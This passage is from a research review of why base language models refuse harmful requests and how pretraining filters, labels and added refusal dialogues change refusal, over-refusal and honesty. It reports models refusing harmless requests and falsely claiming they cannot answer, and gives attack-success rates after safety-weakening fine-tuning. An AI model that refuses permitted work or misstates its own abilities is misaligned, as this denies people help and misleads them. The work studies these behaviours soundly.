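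Some readers suspected that the companies had mixed assistant-style data into pretraining, and one suggested testing Pythia, whose training corpus, the Pile, is public and dates from 2020. The researchers tried Pythia 12B with the labels "User:" and "Assistant:". It refused 13% of harmful requests and often produced nonsense when it didn't refuse. They then added the introduction that normally precedes Vicuna's conversations, which describes an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". With this introduction, Pythia refused every harmful request, often on the grounds that it was unable to comply. The researchers did not report how many harmless requests it refused with the introduction, so it may have been refusing nearly everything.

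Kissane and colleagues credit an earlier paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi and colleagues, 2024), with showing that the base versions of Llama 2 7B and the first Gemma refused requests. Llama 2's pretraining data ends in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so it also refused without having learned from ChatGPT's output.

### Refusal rates in newer base models

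Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 21% of 100 harmful requests, with refusals again identified by the opening words of the response. Supervised fine-tuning raised the rate to 99%. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, reported rates between 16% and 48% for three other base models.

The most useful recent refusal rates are for Olmo 3 7B, because its training data are public. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, 2026) tested the base model on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones with similar wording, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a program. They put each request between the labels "User:" and "Assistant:", sampled eight replies, and used a classifier to judge each whole reply. The model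 refused 56% of the unsafe requests and 5.5% of the safe ones, so its refusals depend on more than alarming words like "kill". When asked how to commit a massacre, it refused all eight times, and one reply began like a commercial assistant's, with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that".

| Base model | Training text from before ChatGPT | Harmful requests refused | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
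| LLaMA 1 7B | Yes | about 50% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Pythia 12B, speaker labels only | Yes | 13% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Pythia 12B, with assistant introduction | Yes | 100% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | Not disclosed | 16% | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 21% | Du and colleagues |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 35% | Yu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | No | 48% | Yu and colleagues |
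| Olmo 3 7B | No | 56% | Wang and colleagues |

The studies used different requests, prompts and ways of recognising a refusal, so the table can't be used to rank the models. Even Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are close relatives, have rates 27 percentage points apart. Still, if base models had learned to refuse mainly from ChatGPT's output, one would expect the oldest models to refuse least, but LLaMA 1 has one of the higher rates.

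### Chatbot text and instruction data

Chatbot text in the corpus is the most obvious explanation for the refusals. Assistants' output has made up a growing share of web crawls since late 2022, and some of it is refusals. The wording of many refusals by Gemma, Qwen and Olmo 3 could have come from a chat model. Wang and colleagues found documents in Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data with paragraphs that begin "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". When they made the model start its reply with "I'm sorry", its activations became more similar to those that such documents produce.

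That similarity doesn't prove that the documents caused the refusals. Wang and colleagues established a causal link for a different behaviour. Replies that began with "Okay" tended to continue with careful mathematical reasoning, so the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout 10 billion tokens of midtraining text and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. When replies began with "Chicken", the retrained model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 37.2%, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text. The training data can therefore determine what a model does after a particular opening. But the researchers didn't make a similar edit for refusals, so the evidence there is still correlational.

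Older base models such as LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and Pythia refused requests without training on chatbot text, so that text can't explain their refusals. It probably taught newer base models how assistants phrase a refusal, and it may have made them refuse more often.

Developers also add instruction data to pretraining on purpose. The technical report on Qwen 2 mentions "high-quality multi-task instruction data" and indicates that earlier Qwen models had it too, which would include Qwen 1.5. The results of Kissane and colleagues offer a further hint. Qwen's base model coped with its chat template, which would be surprising if it had never seen conversations in a similar format. (It may also have seen them in text written by other models, since the Qwen 2 developers used earlier Qwen models to write pretraining data.)

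Ettinger and colleagues also list two instruction datasets in Olmo 3's midtraining mix, Tülu 3 (1.1% of the tokens) and Flan (5%). *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of Flan in the midtraining data of the earlier OLMo 2. Instruction data is thus a plausible source of refusals in both the Qwen and the Olmo families. One could test this by comparing the refusal rates of Olmo 3's released checkpoints from before and after midtraining, but nobody seems to have published the result. This explanation fails for LLaMA 1 and Pythia for the same reason as the first, which is that their developers didn't mix in data written to train assistants.

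### Safety filters and human refusals

A third explanation is that developers remove harmful text from the corpus. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". Such a filter could make a model refuse more often without adding any refusals to the corpus. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 harmful requests, of which 900 get a compliant reply and 100 a refusal. If the filter removes 800 of the compliant replies, 100 of each remain, and a model that matches these frequencies will refuse 50% of the time instead of 10%.

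However, a page where someone refuses to explain how to make a bomb also mentions the bomb, so a filter that judges whole pages may discard the refusal too. A commenter on the post by Kissane and colleagues first suggested filtering explained the refusals better than ChatGPT's output did, then withdrew the explanation because LLaMA 1 also refused. The commenter still thought filtering and chatbot text together might explain why newer base models refuse more eloquently.

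The last explanation is that base models learn to decline from ordinary human text, in which people asked for help refuse or admit that they don't know how. One of the post's authors came to favour this explanation in the discussion that followed, guessing that such apologies are extremely common online. It fits the older models best, because their refusals were blunter than ChatGPT's and were often phrased as an inability to help. It could also explain why the introduction affected Pythia so strongly. As another commenter put it, a base model would probably predict much less scrupulous behaviour from a henchman than from an assistant. Describing the speaker as a polite assistant therefore makes the model more likely to continue with a refusal.

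A commenter searched the Pile for refusals like Pythia's and couldn't find any, which is the main evidence against this explanation. The search doesn't refute the explanation, because a model can produce a sentence it has never seen, but it leaves the explanation without direct support. Forums are also a doubtful source, because people who can't answer a question there mostly stay silent. Staying silent is harder when someone asks you personally, as in an email, a support chat or a conversation in a novel. The labels "User:" and "Assistant:" set up such an exchange.

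Long before ChatGPT, phone assistants and customer-service bots often answered unexpected requests by apologizing and saying they did not understand. If people posted these exchanges online, Pythia and LLaMA 1 could have learned from them that artificial assistants often fail to help. Nobody seems to have tested this.

None of the four explanations accounts for the refusals of all the models. Text from before ChatGPT was enough to produce refusals, most likely because it included dialogue in which a person (or perhaps an early chatbot) declined to help. Chatbot text and instruction data best explain why newer base models refuse in the words of a commercial assistant. Filtering may contribute, but nothing about these models' refusals is specific evidence for it.

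### Whether post-training strengthens refusal or rebuilds it

If base models already refuse, post-training might either strengthen that tendency or build a new mechanism that produces similar replies. Researchers have tried to find out which by comparing the activations of base models with those of their chat versions. They average a model's activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and call the difference between the two averages the refusal direction.

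Kissane and colleagues found strong signs that the Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 chat models inherited refusal from their base models. Adding either the chat model's refusal direction or the base model's own to the base model's activations made it refuse more often, and in both cases the base models refused over 88% of harmful requests. The chat model's direction would be unlikely to work in the base model unless the two handled refusal similarly. The results for LLaMA 1 were less clear, and the researchers concluded that post-training may have changed that model more. Arditi and colleagues had already observed that base models' activations on harmful requests resemble the chat model's refusal direction, although they thought base models didn't use it to refuse.

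Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. They also found that base models were less likely to produce harmful text when a reply began with a refusal phrase. So a base model can already continue a refusal, and post-training may mostly need to make it start one.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) tested whether base models can tell which requests to refuse by fine-tuning them on responses alone, without the requests that had prompted them. The training data included between 100 and 500 refusals for every 1,000 other responses. These models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on requests and responses together, without refusing many more safe requests. They must therefore have used what they had learned in pretraining to match refusals to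 harmful requests. But each refusal in the training data explained the policy behind it, which gave the models a strong clue about which requests to refuse. The base models were also all recent enough to have learned to link refusals with harmful requests from chatbot text.

Du and colleagues found less continuity in Llama 3.1 8B, where the base model's refusal direction had little in common with those of its post-trained versions. Adding it to the activations made the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests but the final chat model only 8%. An intermediate version with only supervised fine-tuning refused 85%, so the loss of effect seems to come mainly from later training or from differences in the fine-tuning data. By contrast, post-training largely kept the model's internal distinction between true and false statements. The base model's direction for separating them worked about as well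 in the chat version as the chat version's own direction, with accuracy differing by less than four percentage points.

The clearest case for a new mechanism comes from *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, September 2026), a study of Olmo 3 7B. It compared the refusal directions of the base and chat models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.155, about twice the 0.070 that random directions with matching statistics rarely exceed, but far below the study's threshold of 0.50 for an inherited mechanism. In contrast, the model's representation of moral content had nearly reached its final pretrained form by the end of pretraining (0.999), and post-training only partly reoriented it (0.757). Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in the chat model is mostly new, with a weak precursor in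 the base model.

Wang and colleagues measured a 56% refusal rate in the same base model, so a weak precursor in the activations doesn't imply that the model rarely refuses. Both results can be right if the base model refuses through a different mechanism, perhaps by predicting what an assistant in a transcript would write. The comparison may also understate the similarity, because it uses activations from the point in the chat template where the assistant's turn begins, which may have little meaning for a base model.

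Reblitz-Richardson also found that the similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 late pretraining checkpoints, all from the final stage, which extends the length of text the model can handle. The model had already trained on the instruction data during midtraining, so we can't infer from the flat result whether that data created the precursor.

Yu and colleagues support an intermediate position. In each of three base models, they found a group of neurons, under 1% of the parameters, that could produce refusals without the rest of the candidate neurons. During Llama 3 8B's safety training, the group changed gradually, and the overlap between successive checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%. However, separate searches of the same checkpoint produced groups that overlapped by only 26%. Because many different groups can produce refusals, a change in the group doesn't necessarily mean that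 the underlying mechanism has changed. The search also selects neurons for their ability to produce refusals together, so it may partly create the mechanism it finds.

On balance, base models already recognise harmful requests and can connect them to refusals, and post-training uses this ability. The extent to which post-training reuses the mechanism that turns recognition into a reply seems to vary between models. More of the mechanism may survive when the pretraining data already contained assistant-style refusals, which would fit the contrast between LLaMA 1 and the two newer models. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Olmo 3 had instruction data and still showed only a weak precursor.

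### False claims of inability

An inability refusal is honest only if the model couldn't have answered. Some of LLaMA 1's inability refusals may have been true, because a model that sometimes just repeats the instruction may well be unable to carry out a complicated request. None of these studies tested this by putting the same request to the model in a different form to see whether it could answer, so nobody knows what share of base models' claims of inability are false. "I can't assist with that" is even harder to classify, because "can't" may mean either that the speaker is unable to help or that the rules forbid it.

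Refusal rates change with the wording of the prompt, which is a good reason to doubt that these claims reflect the model's knowledge. The introduction that raised Pythia's refusals from 13% to 100% did not change its knowledge. Wang and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of Olmo 3's replies and found that its refusal rate for unsafe requests ranged from 18% to 99%, depending on the opening. With "Okay", the rate was 38% or 82%, depending on the punctuation and spacing before the word. The rate was highest after "I'm sorry", partly because the classifier counted the supplied apology as part of the reply. But the same opening also made the model refuse 89% of the safe requests, including ones it would otherwise have answered.

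Someone who doesn't want to help a stranger break into a car may write "sorry, no idea how", whether or not that is true. A base model that has learned from such excuses will tend to claim ignorance in response to improper requests, including some that it could answer. But it may still invent a date when asked for an obscure person's birthday.

Different kinds of refusal also seem to be linked inside a model. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal in instruction-tuned models, including refusals of harmful requests, of tasks beyond the model's abilities and of questions with missing information. Each kind had its own direction in the activations, but they shared a core of features. Strengthening any of the directions made the model refuse more often, even when the request was harmless, and which direction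 was strengthened mainly affected the wording of the refusal. If base models share this structure, which Joad and colleagues did not test, teaching a model to refuse harmful requests could also make it claim inability more often. Developers who add refusals to pretraining text, as in *Safety Pretraining* (2025), can at least choose wording that doesn't misstate what the model can do.

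## Experiments that filter pretraining text or add refusals to it

Several groups have removed, labelled, or rewritten harmful text in a corpus, or turned it into conversations in which someone refuses. They then compared models pretrained on the altered corpus with models pretrained on the original. These experiments are the most direct evidence of how refusals in pretraining text affect a model. They provide much less evidence about honesty, because the researchers sorted text by how dangerous or offensive it was, not by how certain its writers were.

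### Removing bad text or labelling it

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives, of which filtering and labelling worked best. The three goals were to avoid offensive language, not reveal personal information, and write Python code that follows the official style guide. For each goal, an automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text.

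Filtering drops each document whose average score is too low, and repeats the remaining documents to make up the number of tokens. Labelling, which they call conditional training, keeps everything but puts a token meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence. If $x^i$ is the $i$-th sentence and $c^i$ its label, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}} = -\log \hat{p}(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots).$$

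To generate text, one starts with the "good" label and lets the model continue.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 replies to a plumbing question, of which 300 are insulting, and 200 of the insulting replies name the right valve. A model trained on all 1,000 insults the asker 30% of the time. Filtering out the insulting replies also removes 200 correct answers. If each reply is instead preceded by the label "good" or "bad", the model still learns from every reply that names the valve, and it also learns that insults follow "bad" and rarely follow "good".

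Labelling did better than filtering overall, cutting the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering did better only on Python style. On two of the three goals, filtering moved the model's output furthest from that of GPT-3, which Korbak and colleagues used as a stand-in for general ability. Labelling also worked better when it started early. The score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 with labels from the beginning and 0.0018 with labels added halfway through.

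These models were tiny even for 2023, with 124 million parameters and 3.3 billion training tokens, so the numbers are of historical interest, but the idea of labelling has lasted. Korbak and colleagues put falsehoods first in their list of problems with internet text, yet none of their three goals involves truth. This is probably because a classifier can detect an insult from the sentence alone, but to label "She was born on 7 March" as false or overconfident, it would need her actual date of birth.

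### How Safety Pretraining rebuilds a corpus

*Safety Pretraining*, by Maini, Goyal and colleagues, combines filtering and labelling with large amounts of new text. The models have 1.7 billion parameters, and the corpus has about 600 billion tokens, mostly educational web pages from FineWeb-Edu along with programming questions, mathematics and synthetic text.

The work starts by scoring pages for harmfulness from 0 (safe) to 5. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of pages, and two cheaper models then scored the whole corpus. One was Qwen 2.5 7B, which followed the same written instructions, and the other was a small text classifier trained on scored examples. Each page got the higher of the two scores, which lets few harmful pages through but flags many harmless ones. Some other models tested for this job were much worse. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored an article about a student's motorised sunglasses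 4, citing self-harm and "potential radiation exposure".

What happened to a page then depended on its score.

| Score | Treatment | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Kept as it is | Original pages |
| 1 to 3 | Rewritten to explain the risks and context | SafeWeb |
| 4 or 5 | Turned into a request and a refusal | RefuseWeb |
| 4 or 5 | Refusal dialogues rewritten as articles | Moral Education |

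SafeWeb consists of about 100 billion tokens of text that Llama 3.1 8B rewrote in twelve formats, including podcasts and classroom lectures. For instance, it turned a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The model was instructed to put a disclaimer before any sensitive idea and to make each sentence safe to read on its own.

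In the RefuseWeb dialogues, a user asks for something harmful suggested by the original page, and an assistant declines. The assistant is supposed to acknowledge the request without judging the person, say that it cannot fulfil it, explain why the request is harmful, offer an alternative where possible, and stay respectful. Maini and colleagues replaced the speaker labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher. This should tie the refusals to the request rather than to a particular label, which matters because the labels in a prompt strongly affect how often a base model refuses.

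The rule about inability matters most for honesty, because "I'm unable to help with that" is ambiguous. The explanation that follows makes the real reason clear, and the rules include no instruction to claim ignorance. A model that learned only from these dialogues would have little reason to claim that it doesn't know how to pick a lock. But if a model learned the opening sentence without the explanation, its refusals would still be ambiguous.

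The Moral Education texts present the same lessons as blog posts and teaching material, so the lessons are not confined to dialogue. Finally, the researchers marked unsafe passages with a harmfulness tag, a special token that never appears in safe text. They inserted it at random positions so that it made up 5% of each unsafe passage, which worked better than 3% or 10%. The tag makes possible a generation method called SafeBeam, which keeps several candidate continuations, checks how likely each is to be followed by the tag, and discards the half where the tag is most likely.

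### What each addition did

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful response. To test base models, Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as the beginnings of texts for the model to complete. The standard base model produced harmful text 44% of the time, and the safety-pretrained one 11%. The other 89% of the safety-pretrained model's completions could include harmless text on another subject as well as refusals. Maini and colleagues didn't report how often the base models refused.

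They then trained all the models to follow instructions, with some refusals in the data, and the rates dropped to what they call near zero. Next, they trained each model further on grade-school mathematics, which is harmless but is known to weaken safety training. The standard model's rate nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%, which implies that it was about 10% before, higher than "near zero" suggests. The table gives the rate after the mathematics training as each ingredient was added, with accuracy on TriviaQA where they reported it.

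| Pretraining text | Attack success | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages with score 0 | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| With rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 33.0% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | not given |
| With moral education added | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| With harmfulness tag and SafeBeam | 8.4% | not given |

Filtering alone made the results worse. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Moral education lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusal dialogues and 10.2 for the rewritten pages, although they write that moral education brought the largest gain. The tag lowered the rate the most, but only when it was used from pretraining onward. When they introduced it during instruction tuning instead, the rate was about 30%.

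Because the researchers added the ingredients one after another, we can't tell what each would do alone. Refusals might have had a larger or smaller effect without the rewritten pages. Still, this is the kind of evidence that was missing for refusals in existing base models, where chatbot text, instruction data and human dialogue were all plausible sources. Here the researchers added refusals to the corpus, and the resulting model was less willing to comply with harmful requests, even after two rounds of later training. They made the stepwise comparison only after that training, so we don't know how the base model itself responded to requests.

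The result about filtering has held up fairly well. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same data and model size but added the new text from the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never. Until then, the model was trained only on safe pages. Under ordinary generation, the base model trained only on safe pages was the least safe, and the ones given the new text after 20% or 60% of training were the safest. With SafeBeam, adding the new text from the start worked better, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the tag goes with. Models that started later also got less of the new text, so this design doesn't separate the effects of timing and quantity, although safety did not simply rise with quantity.

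*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports something similar for offensive language. Adding text from the forum 4chan until it made up 10% of the corpus gave a base model that was more toxic, without any correction, than one trained on clean text (a score of 49.5 compared with 41.4 on one measure). But prompting and direct changes to the model's activations both worked better at correcting it than at correcting the clean model.

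In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) give another reason why clean text isn't enough: a model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into something harmful. They inserted short comments on safety between the sentences of FineWeb-Edu and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on the result. The models became better at recognising unsafe text and harder to attack. In a smaller test setting built around medical safety, the comments worked better than either filtering or rewriting.

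### Harmless requests refused by mistake

Refusals in the corpus could easily make a model refuse too much. Maini and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this happened. In their introduction they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal", but in their results they report no cost and say the safety-pretrained model was more helpful. They tested 300 harmless requests on controversial or dangerous-sounding subjects, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply complied. With 300 requests and a wrong-refusal rate of around 20%, a difference of about six percentage points between two models could be due to chance. So the results rule out a large increase in wrong refusals but not a modest one.

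Sam and colleagues tested models on everyday requests from the Alpaca dataset. Under ordinary generation, models given the refusals and rewritten pages early complied slightly more often than those given them late or not at all. With SafeBeam, early introduction led to somewhat more refusals, though more of the remaining replies were helpful. The result under ordinary generation shows that refusals in pretraining data don't necessarily make models refuse harmless requests more often. The RefuseWeb dialogues are all about harmful requests and each explains the harm, which gives the model a good deal of information for telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

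Filtering can also cause over-refusal, even when nobody adds refusals to the corpus. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from FineWeb-Edu, as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. For some models they removed whole documents, and for others only the medical words and phrases. After pretraining and chat training, they trained each model to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The models trained with whole documents removed learned this badly, refusing ordinary requests only slightly less often than medical ones. Models trained on text with a placeholder in place of the medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals.

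None of these tests includes questions that the model can't answer. A request for a poem about knives and a request for the birthday of an unknown schoolteacher are both harmless, but a model should comply with the first and decline the second. A low over-refusal rate shows only that the model complies with requests like the first.

### Whether a model admits what a filter removed

When a filter removes a subject from the corpus, researchers know which facts the model is missing. Filtering experiments are therefore well suited to testing whether a model acknowledges gaps in its knowledge or makes up answers, but the two best-known studies didn't measure this.

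In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords. The stricter of their two filters removed every flagged document, about 8% of pretraining documents and 9% of those in the final stage. The milder one used a classifier in the final stage to identify and keep flagged documents that were harmless.

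In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did much the same at Anthropic for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several classifiers to choose the filter, then trained pairs of models on equal numbers of examples, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. They did not disclose the models' size.

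Both groups used multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge related to weapons. Each question has four options, and none of them is "I don't know", so a model that doesn't know the answer has to guess. If we assume that it guesses at random in those cases, a model with accuracy $a$ knows the answers to a share $(a - 0.25)/0.75$ of the questions.

| Study | Text | Accuracy | Implied share of answers known |
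|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Unfiltered | 43.2% | 24% |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Stricter filter | 34.7% | 13% |
| Chen and colleagues | Unfiltered | 33.7% | 12% |
| Chen and colleagues | Filtered | 30.8% | 8% |

In the first study, an honest model that could decline to answer would therefore have declined about 76% of the questions before filtering and 87% after it. The scores don't show whether these models would have done so, because a model that considered all four options equally likely would score the same as one that was certain of a wrong answer.

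The assumption of random guessing is also too simple. O'Brien and colleagues found that three other models could all answer 405 of the original WMDP questions correctly without seeing the question, and that always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the full test. The scores in the table exclude those 405 questions, on which the model with the stricter filter still got 49% right. A model can thus get credit for knowing an answer that it only inferred from how the options are written.

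In a second version of the test, O'Brien and colleagues showed the model only the question and compared the probabilities it gave to each of the four answers. The filtered models scored at chance, which is better evidence that the knowledge was gone, but O'Brien and colleagues again recorded only which answer had the highest probability. The same probabilities would show whether the filtered models had spread probability more evenly across the answers, as a calibrated model should. They have released the models, so without new pretraining, anyone could check this or ask the questions without options and read the replies.

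The researchers also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false beliefs, which would have been bad for honesty had it worked. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite scientific documents on the removed subject to make them wrong, then mixed these into the last stage of training. The attempt failed, since under most attacks these models did no worse on the test than models trained with filtering alone, and sometimes did better, perhaps because they still learned the field's vocabulary from the false documents.

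Rathi and Radford asked models with 1.8 billion parameters common health questions, let them reply freely, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the replies were relevant, coherent and correct. Models trained without medical tokens were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Some replies were circular or meaningless, and one stated that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Others were fluent but false, such as the claim that dry lips can be a symptom of heart disease or cancer. None of the replies that Rathi and Radford describe in their main results is an admission of ignorance.

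This suggests, but does not show, that a model makes up answers about subjects removed from its training text. The judge was not asked to count replies like "I don't know", and chat training on examples that nearly always give an answer would encourage the model to answer. Still, the argument from the training objective predicts this behavior. A filter that removes every page about bone cysts removes the answers along with any replies in which people said they didn't know. The model then has only what it learned from questions on other subjects, and on most of the web, replies to questions usually give an answer.

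Rathi and Radford's refusal training gave a more hopeful result, as the models trained with placeholders easily learned to refuse medical questions. A simple classifier reading the filtered models' activations could also tell medical tokens from others almost as well as with the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models separate what they have been trained on from what they haven't, which would resemble the features for known and unknown names in Gemma 2. That separation may explain why the models learned to refuse so easily, but they may instead have learned to refuse the whole topic. Every medical question in the training set had a refusal as its reply, so a model could succeed without using any information about what it knew. One could test this by leaving some medical facts in the corpus and checking whether the model still answered questions about them.

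The placeholder marked where text had been removed, but Rathi and Radford excluded it from the loss, so the models never learned to produce it. If it had been included, a model might have learned to output the placeholder where medical knowledge was needed, which would be a crude way to signal a gap in its knowledge. Nobody seems to have tried training a model this way.

*DETER* (2026) also uses medicine as the subject to remove, in models of up to about a billion parameters, and combines filtering with training that pushes the model away from medical text. It measures success by how badly a model predicts medical articles and how much further training it needs to catch up with an unfiltered model. The filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens to catch up, and the one with the extra training needed 2.09 million. These figures are useful for judging whether someone could restore the knowledge,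 but they don't measure what the model tells a person who asks about medicine.

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works against knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small share of documents, but works poorly against propensities, such as being rude or trying to comply with a harmful request. As evidence, they retested two instruction-tuned models from *Safety Pretraining*. The one trained on filtered text was only slightly harder to corrupt by further training than the other, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt full of bad examples. By this distinction, admitting ignorance is a propensity, so removing facts gives a model more occasions to admit ignorance but doesn't teach it to do so.

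### How a harm filter can change honesty

These experiments may well have altered hedging, although none was designed to. *Safety Pretraining* trained a small classifier to recognize harmful text, using 9,000 toxic examples, two-thirds of them posts from 4chan and online comments, and 30,000 mostly clean web pages. The classifier could have learned to give text a higher harm score for being written in the style of a comment thread. People also write things like "no idea, sorry" and "might be the battery?" in comment threads, so the filter would then remove casual admissions of ignorance along with the abuse. Whether this happened is unknown, because Maini and colleagues counted harmful phrases before and after treatment but not expressions of doubt.

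Rewriting probably has a larger effect. It replaces a person's awkward, half-certain account of something dangerous with Llama 3.1 8B's version. If a run of 600 billion tokens includes all of SafeWeb once, these rewrites make up a sixth of the text. They were written by a post-trained assistant, and post-training often makes models overconfident. The instructions also asked for disclaimers wherever the content was sensitive. A model that learns from such pages will tend to add caution to subjects that might upset or endanger someone, whether or not it knows the facts. Polite hedges on Stack Exchange cause the same problem.

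The refusal dialogues raise a similar problem. In the notation used earlier for admissions of ignorance, a positive covariance between declining and lacking the answer helps honesty. Whether a request is harmful has no necessary connection with whether the model could answer it, so refusals sorted by harm do not create that covariance. They could even make the model less honest if different kinds of refusal are linked inside the network, as they appear to be in instruction-tuned models.

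Changing the corpus also changes what the model knows. In the experiments of Sam and colleagues, the model that got the new text from the start answered 12.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly, while the one that never got it answered 6.0%. Both figures are far below those in the first study, so they should only be compared with each other. A model that knows half as much needs to be less confident to be equally honest. It may be less confident, at least in its probabilities, because base models with little knowledge have generally been about as well calibrated as those with more. But neither study measured calibration. Sam and colleagues use "improved calibration" to refer to how closely the harmfulness tag matches harmful content.

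A lower attack success rate is not evidence that a model is better calibrated. The rate depends on whether replies to dangerous requests are harmful, and a reply can be harmless without being honest. Suppose one model complies with 40 of 100 harmful requests and a safer model complies with only 8. The safer model explains its refusal in 30 cases, produces nonsense in 12, and claims in 50 that it doesn't know how, although it could answer if asked in another way. Its attack success rate is a fifth of the first model's, but half its replies are false statements about itself. Either model might also invent every answer if asked for 100 obscure birthdays, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

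The connection could also run the other way. A model that doesn't know how to make a poison and says so would score well on both harmlessness and honesty. To find out which is happening, researchers would need to report the harm score along with the model's confidence and accuracy on ordinary factual questions and the reasons it gives when it declines.

### The experiment on hedging that is missing

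No published experiment appears to have filtered pretraining text by how much it hedges or admits ignorance, or repeated such text to give it more weight. The nearest attempts used fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to express uncertainty when the probability of its answer was low. It learned this only roughly, but the answers it hedged were wrong more often than the rest. Teaching it to express certainty when the probability was high worked less well, because the answers it called certain were not significantly more accurate than the others. Accuracy was 63% when the hedge came before the answer and 80% when it came after.

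*Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) describes a similar approach with Google's Gemini 1.0 models, both before and after post-training. The training examples were the models' own answers with phrases of uncertainty added. Leaving out the wrong answers made no significant difference to the result. In both studies, researchers matched the hedges to a model's confidence, so neither study shows what a model learns from the hedges in web text, which reflect the writer's own confidence or politeness.

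A controlled comparison would train the same model on several versions of one corpus, keeping the number of tokens and the order of documents fixed. Editing individual sentences would be better than dropping every document with a lot of hedging, which would remove forums and research papers. A difference in honesty could then be due to the missing facts or the missing question-and-answer format.

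| Version of the corpus | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | The baseline |
| Hedges deleted, so that "I think it's 1952" becomes "It's 1952" | Whether hedges teach a model anything beyond the words themselves |
| An equal number of words such as "also" and "really" deleted | Whether any difference comes from the editing |
| Existing replies of "I don't know" repeated | Whether the amount of admitted ignorance matters |
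| The same number of repeats, but only for replies about rarely mentioned facts | Whether it matters where the admissions are |

The most important comparison is between the last two rows, which have the same number of admissions. If the model trained on the last version were better at declining the right questions, the difference would have to come from where the admissions occur, as in the earlier example with three corpora of birthdays.

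Researchers running this experiment would have to use a model to classify each hedge in context, and have people check a sample, because phrase lists misclassify negated and polite markers. They would also have to leave out instruction data and synthetic text, or edit them in the same way, so that the model being trained couldn't learn an assistant's hedges from them. The test questions should include names that don't occur in any altered sentence, to distinguish a general habit from memorised replies.

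Researchers can measure the results of these experiments with existing methods. The sampling method of Nakkiran and colleagues measures a model's confidence and shows whether it has the answer. Researchers can then count how often the model says "I don't know" when it has the answer and when it doesn't, and check whether its hedged answers are wrong more often than its plain ones. Adding a set of harmful requests would show whether learning to admit ignorance makes a model more likely to refuse such requests, or vice versa.

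The compute needed for these experiments is manageable. Rathi and Radford found that models smaller than 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for their question-answering tests, so the minimum is about that size. Training a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. This would take a little over 4,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak speed. Five versions with three runs each would need about 65,000 processor-hours, compared with well over a million for the largest Olmo 3 model.

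## Experiments that write uncertainty into the training text

Several groups have written uncertainty into training data instead of relying on what people post on the web. They have to decide which questions should get "I don't know" as the reply, ideally the ones the model can't answer. Someone who writes a whole corpus from chosen sources knows what it leaves out, and could add "I don't know" replies to questions about the missing material.

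### A corpus written from Wikipedia

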